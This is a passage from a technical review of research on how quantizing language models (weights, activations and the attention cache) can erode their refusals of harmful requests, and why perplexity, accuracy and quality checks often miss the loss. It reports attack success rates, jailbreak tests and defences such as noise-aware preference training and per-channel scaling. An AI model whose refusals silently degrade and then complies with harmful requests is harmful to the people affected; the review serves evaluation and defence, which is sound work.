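| SmoothQuant, 4-bit | 10.35 | 29% | 55.19% |
| OmniQuant, 8-bit | 9.85 | 22% | 33.46% |
| OmniQuant, 4-bit | 10.79 | 34% | 47.11% |

The paper describes losses like these as hidden because the model stays about as useful as before, but a 19% rise in perplexity isn't hidden. llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format raised the perplexity of Llama 3 8B by 2.8%, so anyone who held 8-bit activations to that standard would reject this build. It is less clear that a real pipeline would reject it, since ExecuTorch's developers reported the same 19% rise for their 4-bit Llama 3 8B and kept it.

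The same paper has a better example of a hidden loss, though it comes from *sparsification* rather than quantization. Sparsification saves computation by setting the smallest activations to zero. With a quarter of the activations at zero, WikiText perplexity rose only from 8.05 to 8.09, but the ASR reached 28.85%. This shows that disturbing the activations can remove many refusals while barely changing WikiText scores.

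The size of the error is one of two reasons to doubt that 8-bit activations usually do this much damage. Rounding error grows in proportion to the step between levels, so going from 8 bits to 4 should multiply it by about 17. But the standard deviation that Zhang and colleagues fitted to SmoothQuant's error, measured at the input to each feed-forward block, grew only from 0.027 to 0.035, a factor of 1.3. OmniQuant's grew by a similar factor. Most of the error at 8 bits therefore probably came from something other than ordinary rounding, possibly clipping or a fault in the set-up. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

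The other reason is the prompt format. The tests put every request into one generic instruction template instead of each model's own chat format. Developers train refusal in the chat format, so the original model may have been closer to complying than its score of 0.19% suggests. The template can't explain the whole shift, because the original model was tested with it too, but it may have made the shift larger.

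### Early layers and a training defence

Zhang and colleagues then replaced real quantizers with random noise, whose shape they matched to the errors they had measured, and added it to ten models at increasing strengths. The ASR climbed to a peak and then dropped as the models began to produce strings like "####". These are the peaks for noise at the input to the feed-forward blocks:

| Model | ASR, original → peak | Perplexity, original → peak |
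|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.3% → 56.7% | 7.84 → 7.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% → 37.5% | 5.74 → 5.81 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 34.6% → 73.2% | 6.13 → 6.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% → 69.2% | 8.05 → 14.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0% → 82.6% | 6.71 → 24.79 |

The first three rows support the paper's claim that models lose safety before they lose usefulness, but the last two don't. The paper says approximation raised Llama-3.1-8B's ASR to 69.23% with almost no effect on utility, yet its table shows perplexity nearly doubling at that point. All the results are worst cases, because the researchers picked the noise strength that gave the highest ASR for each model.

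Kaya's random errors in the weights didn't move the ASR in a consistent direction, whereas this noise raised it everywhere. This may be partly because most of these models started with an ASR near zero, so it could hardly fall. The noise was also strong enough to break some of the models.

To find out which layers mattered, the researchers added noise to every layer from a chosen starting point to the last, then moved the starting point progressively later. Once the first four to seven layers were free of noise, depending on the model, noise in all the others had little effect. This makes sense because every later layer builds on an error made in the first. A converter could therefore keep a few early layers at higher precision, using only modestly more memory.

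Their defence, *QuadA*, uses this finding during preference training. The developer runs DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, adding noise to the sensitive early layers on each forward pass at the strength that had raised the ASR most. The noise had scattered the activations for harmful prompts among those for harmless prompts, so an extra term in the training objective keeps the activations for different harmful prompts similar. Training took one pass over 73,900 examples.

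With noise present, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 61.84% after ordinary DPO and 0.19% after QuadA. None of the ten models exceeded 1.05% after QuadA. Against an attack that hides the request in a word puzzle, QuadA lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR from 75.3% to 0.2%, compared with 58.4% after ordinary DPO.

These figures are impressive, but they were surprisingly sensitive to the choice of training noise. With noise 10% stronger, Llama-3.1-8B's ASR was 45.79%. The tests also used artificial noise, and the paper gives no results for SmoothQuant or OmniQuant builds of the retrained models. It also doesn't report how often those models refuse harmless requests, so some of the gain could be over-refusal. QuadA is also a task for the model's developer, not for someone who converts a downloaded file.

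### Two very different results at 8 bits

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the keys and values, which are also activations, using a dynamic scale and zero point for each token. On the same 520 AdvBench requests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 483 at 8 bits and 484 at 16 bits. Across all 11 models they tested, the AdvBench refusal rate changed by at most 0.6 percentage points at 8 bits.

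Scale granularity could explain much of the difference from the 41.92%. The only quantization formula Zhang and colleagues give divides by the largest value in the whole tensor. If they used one scale per tensor throughout, a single token with an extreme value would have made the quantization steps coarser for every other token in the request.

Xu and colleagues tested granularity directly by rounding one layer at a time to 3 bits. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, one scale per tensor cost the model 290 of its 515 refusals, and one scale per token cost it none. In Mistral-7B's most sensitive layer, the loss fell from 22.3% to 6.7%. But in Qwen2.5-7B's first layer it rose from 82.9% to 96.9%, so finer scales don't always help. (The two formats also differed in whether they used a zero point.)

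The studies differed in more than granularity. One rounded the inputs to feed-forward blocks, the other rounded keys and values, and they used different templates and judges. A cleaner test would round the same activations of the same model to 8 bits at both granularities and count refusals.

### Rounding the cache below 8 bits

The cache study covers models from 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters and 1,894 prompts. AdvBench supplies 520 of these and HarmBench 320, and the rest come from XSTest, an instruction-following test and a set of 63 that the researchers wrote. WildGuard, a 7B safety classifier, labelled each reply as refusing or complying. The main measure is the *conditional flip rate*:

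conditional flip rate = (requests the original refused and the build fulfilled) ÷ (requests the original refused)

The paper's best-known result is that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, while its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original's. The rate counts lost refusals and ignores new ones, however. Here are both for seven of the models with a 4-bit cache. The gains follow from the published rates by arithmetic:

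| Model | Rise in perplexity | Refusals on AdvBench | Lost | Gained | Shift in refusal rate on HarmBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 19% | 504 → 486 | 24 | 6 | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 9% | 488 → 478 | 18 | 8 | −2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 3% | 328 → 322 | 50 | 44 | −2.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3% | 478 → 460 | 26 | 8 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 484 → 491 | 4 | 11 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 515 → 514 | 1 | 0 | +0.3 |
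| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,900-fold | 515 → 52 | 465 | 2 | −44.4 |

Mistral-7B lost 50 refusals and gained 44, so its refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points, from 63.1% to 61.9%. Its churn, the share of requests where the outcome changed in either direction, was 18%. With a 3-bit cache, it refused slightly more requests than the original model. The 15.2% of original refusals that it lost therefore mostly reflects churn, not a shift towards compliance.

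Phi-3.5-mini shows the most convincing loss of refusal at 4 bits, since it refused less often on both sets. It is also the smallest of the 11 models and the only one of a size that people run on phones. Its perplexity rose by 19%, so a strict perplexity check would detect a change here too. Yi-1.5-9B comes closest to a loss that perplexity would miss, with 26 refusals lost, 8 gained and hardly any change in perplexity, but it refused more often on HarmBench than before. At 3 bits, its refusal rate fell on both sets, from 91.9% to 74.6% and from 44.1% to 33.4%, but its perplexity also rose by 26%.

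Qwen2.5-7B's collapse would be hard to miss. With a perplexity of about 45,000, the model could no longer predict ordinary text, and its pass rate on the instruction-following test fell from 70% to 17%. On XSTest, WildGuard labeled 97.2% of the 4-bit version's responses to harmless requests as refusals, yet the model refused only 10% of harmful requests on AdvBench. It seems more likely that the model's output had become incoherent than that it had learned to favor harmful requests.

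WildGuard sometimes mislabels gibberish. Xu and colleagues found 16 cases in which it counted short, garbled replies from Llama-3.1-8B as refusals. But when two people labelled 200 replies from four models, including Qwen2.5-7B, their agreed labels matched WildGuard's on 94%.

At 2 bits, every model refused far fewer of the harmful requests in AdvBench, and perplexity rose about tenfold or more. The 2-bit versions refused between 48% and 99% of the harmless requests in XSTest, so they had largely lost the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

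The flip rate at 4 bits showed no upward trend as the cache grew longer. The researchers put between 512 and 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text in front of 100 requests for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The result is mildly reassuring for people who use a phone model to read long documents, although only two models were tested and the filler text was harmless.

### How outlier channels could affect refusal

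In the paper's explanation, if one scale covers a range R with b bits, the step size is R/(2^b − 1), and the average squared rounding error is the step squared divided by 12. Every channel gets the same error, however small its own values are. Suppose an outlier channel has a range of 100 and a channel that helps trigger refusal has a range of 5. At 4 bits the step is 6.7, which is wider than the second channel's range, so nearly all its information is lost. At 8 bits the step is 0.39, so the second channel's range spans about 13 steps.

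With a scale of its own, the refusal channel would have a step of 5/15 = 0.33 even at 4 bits. The squared error on such channels falls by this fraction:

1 − (average of R_c²) ÷ R²

Here R_c is the range of each refusal-related channel. In the example, the error falls by 1 − 25/10,000, or 99.75%. But if the refusal channel is one of the outliers, with a range of 95, a separate scale removes only about 10% of the error. Finer scales would then do little for refusal, and the remedy is to use more bits.

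Xu and colleagues add a signal-to-noise argument to explain why perplexity might not register the damage. Let h be a vector of d activations, and let rounding add noise of variance σ² in every direction. The signal-to-noise ratio is ‖h‖²/(dσ²) for the whole vector. For the r directions that carry refusal it is ‖h_r‖²/(rσ²), where h_r is the part of h that lies along them. Dividing the second by the first gives

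α = (‖h_r‖²/r) ÷ (‖h‖²/d)

which compares the energy per dimension in the refusal directions with the average. If the average energy is 1 and σ² is 0.01, the whole vector has a ratio of 100. A refusal direction with an energy of 0.01 has a ratio of 1, so the noise is as large as the signal.

The algebra is correct, but the strength of the argument depends on α, which nobody measured. The abstract says refusal features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the full representation. That figure follows from assuming that α is between 0.001 and 0.01, a range the researchers chose because it would fit their results.

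They did measure the error along a refusal direction in two models at 3 bits. It was 8.2 times larger in Qwen2.5-7B than in Mistral-7B, but the total error was also 4.5 times larger, which accounts for more than half of the difference on a multiplicative scale.

### Per-Channel Reduction

The same reasoning gives a diagnostic, which Xu and colleagues call *Per-Channel Reduction* (PCR). A tester rounds the cache of one layer at a time to 3 bits, leaves the others at 16, and finds the layer that costs the most refusals. For that layer, the tester compares two kinds of scale:

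PCR = 1 − (flip rate with per-channel scales) ÷ (flip rate with one scale per tensor)

In Mistral-7B's layer 3, using separate scales instead of one reduced the flip rate from 34.2% to 7.9%, a 77% reduction, which is the layer's PCR. A high PCR suggests that outliers are reducing precision in the channels that refusal depends on, and the paper then recommends a scale for every 64 channels. For a low PCR, it recommends keeping the most sensitive layers of the cache at 16 bits. It adjusts this choice according to how many layers cause problems on their own.

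The remedies often worked. With a 4-bit cache, keeping the first two layers at 16 bits cut Qwen2.5-7B's flip rate from 90.3% to 1.9%. Grouped scales cut Gemma-2-9B's flip rate from 91.8% to 2.7% at 2 bits, but reduced Mistral-7B's only from 15.2% to 7.3% at 4 bits.

However, the paper understates the memory increase for Qwen2.5-7B. Its figure of 7% is the share of layers protected. Two layers at 16 bits and 26 at 4 bits average 4.9 bits, so the cache is 21% larger than with 4 bits throughout. For Phi-3.5-mini at 3 bits, the recommended fix keeps 15 of 32 layers at 16 bits, which averages 9.1 bits. A plain 8-bit cache would be smaller, and it lost only 0.6% of the model's refusals on AdvBench.

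PCR is calculated from very few replies. Gemma-2-9B scored 100% because per-channel scales restored all three of its lost refusals. When the researchers drew 1,000 random calibration sets of the advertised size, 20 prompts, Mistral-7B's PCR ranged from 0% to 100% (5th to 95th percentile), and 96% of Gemma-2-9B's sets contained no lost refusals, which leaves the ratio undefined. The researchers now advise testers to add prompts when the result is uncertain.

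They also derived the decision thresholds from models in the study, so correct predictions for those models are weak evidence. OLMo-2-7B, which they held out, is a better test. For that model, PCR indicated that grouped scales were the fix, and they cut the flip rate on 200 new requests from 58% to zero. The diagnosis needed all 63 calibration prompts because the set of 20 again produced no flips.

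Someone converting a model might do better to skip the diagnosis and choose a cache quantizer such as KIVI, which already gives each key channel its own scale. This works because the device expands the cache to 16 bits before it computes attention, so the scales don't have to be factored out of an integer sum. KIVI cut Qwen2.5-7B's flip rate at 4 bits from 90.3% to 13.8%, and it did not raise the rate in any of the eight models tested.

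Keys need the most care, because rounding them alone caused at least three-quarters of the damage at 4 bits in most of the models, though not in Phi-3.5-mini.

Rotation, which Meta's SpinQuant build also uses, is less dependable. With a 2-bit cache, it removed all flips in Gemma-2-9B but increased them in Qwen2.5-7B from 80.2% to 92.4%.

The simplest measure was a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests. With a 4-bit cache, the prompt lowered the flip rate of Mistral-7B from 15.2% to 0.6% and that of Phi-3.5-mini from 4.8% to zero. With a 2-bit cache, it made four of the nine models worse.

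### Measurements on phones

All the cache experiments ran on desktop or server graphics cards, and most simulated the rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. In their ICML abstract, Xu and colleagues describe cache quantization as a default in server software such as vLLM. They tested vLLM itself on one model, the fragile Qwen2.5-7B, with 100 requests. The model lost 7 of 99 refusals when the cache used an 8-bit floating-point format that keeps three bits for the digits of each number, and 30 with one that keeps two. With simulated 8-bit integers, it had lost 1 in 515 refusals, so the number of bits alone is a poor guide to the risk.

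On laptops, llama.cpp keeps the cache at 16 bits unless the user chooses a smaller format. Its quantized cache formats use one scale for every 32 values, which is finer than the per-token scales in most of these tests. They may therefore do less harm at the same number of bits, but neither paper tested them.

Researchers have published speed, memory use and some accuracy figures for phone NPUs, but nobody seems to have published a refusal rate for replies generated on one. The 41.92% result probably doesn't carry over to GENIE, whose 16-bit activations have far finer steps. It is more worrying for a chip that uses 8-bit activations with one static scale per tensor, especially if the converter set that scale from a few Wikipedia articles.

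## Can an accuracy or perplexity check detect a loss of refusal?

Accuracy and perplexity checks can detect a build that has broken down, but they can easily miss one that still works well but refuses less. One reason is that changes to individual answers can cancel out in the total score. Suppose quantization turns 60 right answers wrong and 60 wrong answers right on a 1,000-question test. Accuracy stays the same, although 12% of the answers have switched between right and wrong.

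Averaging over many test items can also hide a loss of refusal. Suppose a developer averages results over 5,000 items, of which 100 are harmful requests. If the quantized build refuses 20 fewer of those requests than the original, refusal falls by 20 points but the average falls by only 0.4, which is easy to dismiss as noise. The usual conversion checks contain no harmful requests, so they would not show even this small drop.

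Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the flip measure in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. It is a form of churn that counts only answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the 16-bit originals, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

Many wrong answers turn right, even though each four-choice question has only one right option, because models are less sure of their wrong answers and a small error from quantization changes a larger share of them. A 4-bit build of Llama-2-70B changed 5.0% of the right answers on the MMLU benchmark and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. If 10% of its right answers change, it loses 60. If 30% of its wrong answers change and half of those become right, it gains 60, so its accuracy stays the same.

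Perplexity can hide changes in the same way because it depends on the average log-probability of the tokens. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.4 each and a quantized build gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the perplexity is 2.5 for both. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization seemed to add roughly symmetric noise to the log-probabilities of a WikiText test set, which would leave the average almost unchanged.

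### Quality scores and refusal in 51 builds

None of those benchmarks measures refusal. In June 2026, Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* tested whether a build that keeps its quality can skip a safety test. The audit covers 51 builds of Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B), Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. Forty are GGUF files, ranging from 16 bits down to the 2-bit Q2_K format, and 11 are 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ builds. Six of the 51 serve as baselines for the other 45. The baselines for the two 7B models are 8-bit files.

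Each build answered 735 ordinary prompts, including requests for summaries and code. BERTScore compared the replies with reference answers by meaning, ROUGE-L compared them by shared sequences of words, and a third score measured coherence. Another 468 prompts tested refusal, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias.

Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its BERTScore falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. Nine builds made the list. The refusal rates behind it come from a keyword search, but a model, Gemma 3 12B, also judged the replies. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a longer report from Kadadekar's research project, gives both results for most of the nine:

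| Build | BERTScore | Refusal, by keywords | Refusal, by judge (where given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
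| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |

Mistral-7B at Q2_K narrowly missed the list because its BERTScore fell by 2.1 points. Llama-3.2-3B at Q4_K_M arguably belongs on it, since its BERTScore fell by 0.9 points and its refusal by exactly 10. But the judge found that this model refused every harmful request before and after conversion.

Results varied greatly by format. The last two columns give the largest change in either direction, in percentage points:

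| Format | Builds | Hidden dangers | Largest change, by keywords | Largest change, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 18.6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 56.8 | 9.1 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 61.8 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 68.2 | 51.4 |

(For Q2_K, the paper gives 16.4 by judge, but the judge's rates for individual builds support the longer report's 9.1.)

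Kadadekar treats Q5_K_M as the lowest precision at which no build failed the audit's wider safety review. That cutoff may be slightly too strict, because the only Q4_K_M build to fail was Phi-2, whose truthfulness score had risen by 11 points. The truthfulness test had 50 questions, too few to reliably detect a change smaller than about 28 points.

### Keywords and judges

The keyword search looked for about 15 phrases. According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), it misses hedged refusals and contractions such as "I can't". The search measured a refusal rate of 23.6% for 8-bit Mistral-7B, while the judge measured 91.3%. For Llama-3.2-1B at Q2_K, the keyword rate fell from 93.6% to 36.8%, but the judge's rate fell only from 100% to 97.7%. Some of that gap could come from judge error, since judges can misclassify garbled text as a refusal.

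To check the judge, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies. The two models agreed on 89.9% of them, and neither the nine hidden dangers nor the near miss changed category. This agreement is only limited support for the list, because a keyword search produced it and both judges could disagree with that search. By the first judge's labels, both GGUF builds on the list lost only 3.6 points of refusal, well short of 10.

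The AWQ and GPTQ losses are better supported. By the judge's measure, refusal fell by more than 20 points in all five builds for which the table gives its result. The largest falls it measured for these formats, 56.8 and 51.4 points, exceed those of any small model, so they must come from a 7B model, probably Mistral. If so, the keyword search greatly understated Mistral's loss, since a rate that starts at 23.6% can't fall by 50 points.

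### Did quantization cause the losses?

The comparisons for the seven AWQ and GPTQ builds mix a change of precision with a change of runtime. Kadadekar ran these builds in the Transformers library but ran all the GGUF files, including the baselines, in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp. Banterhearts acknowledges that the change of runtime may have contributed to the differences. Running the 16-bit originals in Transformers on the same prompts would have been a simple control.

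The chat format could also have differed between builds. Banterhearts reports that every build of a model received the same prompt templates. But Ollama normally applies a chat template stored with the model, while a Transformers script has to apply one explicitly, so identical prompts in the script don't guarantee identical input to the model. Phi-2's replies hint at such a difference. At 16 bits, its refusals most often began "I'm sorry but as". After GPTQ, the most common opening was "answer 1 research and identify", which reads more like the continuation of a worksheet than a chat reply, although a badly damaged model might also write this.

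The rise in quality is stronger evidence of a mismatch. In Llama-3.2-1B, ROUGE-L rose by 25.8 points with AWQ and 27.3 with GPTQ, and BERTScore also rose by nearly equal amounts. The two quantizers make different rounding errors, so they are unlikely to improve a model this much or by nearly the same amount, but they did share a runtime. The Q4_K_M build, which ran in Ollama like its baseline, gained only 1.9 points of BERTScore.

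Another explanation, offered in Banterhearts, is that a model that complies with harmful requests scores higher because it writes longer, more fluent replies than one that refuses. But the quality scores came from a separate set of ordinary prompts, so this could explain the increase only if the original model had refused many of those. If the change of runtime raised the scores, it may also have hidden a real loss of quality, which a developer might have noticed by testing the original and the build in the same runtime.

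A fall of 62 points also looks unusual compared with other audits of AWQ. Prasad and Pal found that attack success fell or held steady in seven of nine AWQ builds. In Kaya's tests, AWQ changed Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts by only one point. Kadadekar's AWQ build of the same model, however, refused almost 23 points less often. The prompts and conversion software differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other.

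The GGUF builds avoid most of these problems because they ran in the same software as their baselines. According to the judge's labels, none of their refusal rates fell by as much as 10 points. The audit is therefore good evidence that AWQ and GPTQ builds need a safety test, but weaker evidence that quantization itself caused large losses of refusal that a quality check would miss.

Kadadekar also correlated quality scores with safety scores within each model. In all 36 pairings of a quality score with a safety score, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. Unrelated measures would produce nearly the same result. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, all six models would have the same sign only once in 32 times, so about 35 of the 36 pairings would be mixed by chance. The finding shows that none of these quality scores tracked safety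 consistently, but it doesn't show that better quality goes with worse safety in any particular model.

### When a quality check works

By keyword counts, 17 of the 45 builds in the published rows lost at least 10 points of refusal. A quality check that rejected any build losing more than 2 points of BERTScore would have caught 7 of those 17 and also rejected 3 of the other 28. That is better than chance, but it misses more than half of the losses.

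An accuracy or perplexity check can detect a loss of refusal when output quality collapses too. With AWQ, GPTQ and Q2_K, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 13 to 14 points of BERTScore and 25 to 50 points of refusal, measured by keyword count. Across all eight of that model's builds, the correlation between the two changes was 0.94. A 4-bit attention cache wrecked both Qwen2.5-7B's refusals and its language, so a perplexity check would have exposed the problem.

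A developer should therefore take a bad quality score seriously, but a good score is much less informative because a model can lose many refusals and still be able to write a summary.

### Internal probes and the wording of refusals

Measurements inside the model might offer a cheaper warning than reading its replies. Kadadekar tried four of them on the AWQ and GPTQ builds, and none separated the hidden dangers from the rest:

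- **Uncertainty about the first token.** According to Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146*, AWQ made the models less certain of how to begin a reply and GPTQ made them more certain, yet both produced hidden dangers.
- **The refusal direction.** It kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's direction in every build. (A cosine of 1 means that the direction hasn't changed.)
- **Confidence.** Changes in how confident the models were had almost no relationship with changes in the wording of refusals.
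- **Safety-related neurons.** Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was true of safe-looking and dangerous builds alike.

This was a poor test of whether the probes can detect a loss of refusal. It covered only 11 builds, and all of them had lost at least 12 points of refusal by keyword count. The four that weren't hidden dangers were Qwen builds whose quality had also fallen. A probe that detected lost refusals perfectly would also have failed to separate the hidden dangers from these four, because it would have flagged all 11 builds.

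Kadadekar had more success with the wording of the refusals themselves. As builds refused less, their remaining refusals tended to grow longer and to begin in more varied ways. The *Refusal Template Stability Index* (RTSI) combines four features: the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length. For each feature i,

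RTSI = Σ wᵢ φᵢ

where φᵢ is the size of the change from the baseline, rescaled so that the largest change in the audit is 1. The weight wᵢ is larger for features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk. This put 23 of the 45 builds in the low-risk group and flagged the other 22, including all nine hidden dangers and the near miss.

However, Kadadekar tested the index on the same 45 builds used to fit it. Kadadekar also left out one build at a time, recalculated the weights from the other 44 and scored the missing build, with the same result. But the features and the cutoff stayed the same, and the other 44 usually included close relatives of the missing build. For example, when the AWQ build of Llama-3.2-1B was left out, the GPTQ build of the same model still helped to set the weights. A fairer test would leave out all builds of a model at once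 or, better still, use a new set of models.

A much simpler rule does just as well on these builds. Flagging every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K file would catch the same ten builds and leave 22 in the low-risk group, without reading any replies. That rule also benefits from hindsight, but its success shows that a perfect score on this set proves little.

The index also saves little work over a direct test. To calculate it, a developer has to send harmful requests to both the original model and the quantized build and collect the refusals. A direct test adds only the step of labeling the replies.

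### Changed answers behind a steady bias score

In a 2026 comparison of 50 quantized models, Hua and colleagues found that bias grew by up to 18.6% towards some social groups and shrank by up to 14.1% towards others. These changes could cancel out in the overall score. Likewise, the overall refusal rate could stay steady if a model refused less often in one category of harm, such as hacking, and more often in another.

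Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, studied something closer to refusal. They gave three models 12,148 questions that invite a stereotype but don't contain enough information to answer, so the right choice is always "unknown". Each model answered every question five times. The researchers then took the questions on which the original had never chosen the stereotype, and counted those on which the quantized build did so at least once:

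| Model | 4-bit: perplexity | 4-bit: newly biased | 3-bit: perplexity | 3-bit: newly biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4.0% | 2.2% | +27.5% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | +2.8% | 5.6% | +10.2% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +10.5% | 3.4% | +83.3% | 21.1% |

The abstract says that perplexity rose by under 3% at 4 bits in all three models, but the paper's table shows a rise that small only for Mistral-7B. This weakens the evidence that perplexity can miss a change in behavior, but doesn't eliminate it, because Mistral-7B had the smallest rise in perplexity at 4 bits and the most answers that were newly biased.

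Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since the replies were sampled and one stereotyped answer out of five was enough to count. In the 8-bit builds, 0.1% to 0.9% of questions were newly biased, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The count also leaves out questions on which bias disappeared. But at 3 bits, the average share of stereotyped answers also rose from 17.5% to 24.2%, and "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. A direct test of bias would therefore have found the problem even without comparing individual answers.

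An average bias score can also improve without the model becoming fairer. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that quantization moved one stereotype score towards 50%, the value for a model with no preference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The models had become less certain about both kinds of sentence.

Even a refusal test can miss a drop in how often a model rebuts stereotypes. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested large 2026 models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, on open-ended answers to prompts containing stereotypes. Down to 4.0 bits per weight, the quantized models' rebuttal rates stayed within 5 points of the originals'. At 2.8 bits and below, rebuttal rates fell by 25 to 54 points, while scores on refusal and multiple-choice checks changed by only 3 to 8 points. Some of these low-bit models failed obviously, mostly repeating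 the prompt, but two still wrote fluently and endorsed the stereotype more often.

### What each measure can detect

**Calibration loss** is the error that a quantizer minimises on its sample text, and it can't show whether refusal has gone up or down. For weights W, inputs X and a rounding error E, the output error that GPTQ minimises is

‖(W + E)X − WX‖² = ‖EX‖²

Reversing the sign of the error E leaves a layer's loss exactly the same. Yet when Kaya added E and −E separately to the same model, compliance moved in opposite directions. A very large loss in one layer can indicate that the conversion went wrong, but a small loss is no evidence about refusal.

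**Perplexity** works well for finding builds that can no longer predict ordinary text. Within each of Rath and Maliakkal's models, perplexity and the number of newly biased answers generally rose together as precision fell, so perplexity gives some indication of how much a model has changed. But the relationship differed so much between models that no single threshold would work for all of them. Small rises aren't safe to ignore either, because in Kaya's experiment half of the real rounding error made Llama-3.2-3B stricter while barely affecting how well it predicted text.

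**Benchmark accuracy** also measures only the questions in the benchmark, and it can hide changes even there, because answers that go from wrong to right cancel out answers that go from right to wrong. Counting the changes in both directions, called flips, solves the second problem and takes almost no extra work if the developer has saved the original model's answers, but it still covers only the benchmark's questions.

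**KL divergence** comes closest to measuring the change itself, since it compares the two models' predictions token by token. Dutta and colleagues found that it ranked builds almost exactly as flips did on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.981. It is harder to interpret across different models and texts. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 altered copies of 19 models with their originals and found that, for small changes,

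share of most likely tokens that change ≈ κ × √KL

where κ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 depending on the model and the text. Llama 3 8B's Q4_K_M build has a KL divergence of 0.031 on WikiText, which would imply that anywhere from 2% to 10% of its most likely tokens had changed. llama.cpp's direct count was about 8%.

Felicio instead recommends *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. Its value was close to the share of changed tokens without any conversion factor. In 11% of pairs of builds measured on different models and texts, KL was lower for the build with more changed tokens. The same was true of total variation in 1% of pairs.

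Either measure can miss a loss of refusal if the developer averages it over a long text. Suppose the probability that a model opens its reply with a refusal falls from 90% to 40%, and the rest of a 200-token refusal is as predictable as before. The KL divergence at the first token is 0.55, but the average over the reply is less than 0.003, which is lower than Q6_K's score on WikiText. Measuring only the first few tokens of replies to harmful requests would avoid that dilution. The developer would still have to check which way the probabilities moved, because a build that has become much stricter can have as high a divergence as one that has stopped refusing.

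## Why can refusal change while general ability does not?

A small error in a model's weights can make it answer a request that it only just refused before, but the same error does not change decisions the model makes by a wide margin. This explanation has the most evidence, though researchers have also proposed damage to the refusal direction, damage to the weights that safety depends on, and a loss of the ability to recognise danger. Developers cannot yet use any of these explanations to predict which builds will change.

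Quantization can change refusal without a matching loss of general ability. Kaya measured general damage by how much worse each quantized build was than its original model at predicting the original's replies to harmless prompts. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MXFP4 format did almost twice as much damage by this measure as the default 4-bit format, but only the default format shifted compliance. Llama-3.2-3B had the least damage of the three models at 4 bits but the largest shift in compliance on jailbreak prompts.

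### Narrow margins

Suppose a model can open its reply with either a refusal or an answer. The *margin* m is the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the answer, so the model refuses when m is positive. Quantization changes the margin to m + ε. If ε follows a Gaussian distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s, the decision flips when ε pushes the margin past zero:

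P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. When the margin is half the size of s, m/s = 0.5 and the decision flips about 31% of the time. At m/s = 3, it flips about 0.1% of the time.

The same error can therefore flip many more answers on one set of prompts than on another. If 50 of 1,000 quiz questions have a ratio of 0.5 and the rest have a ratio of 3, about 17 answers flip on average. For a set of 1,000 jailbreak prompts in which 500 have a ratio of 0.5 and the rest have a ratio of 3, the average rises to about 155.

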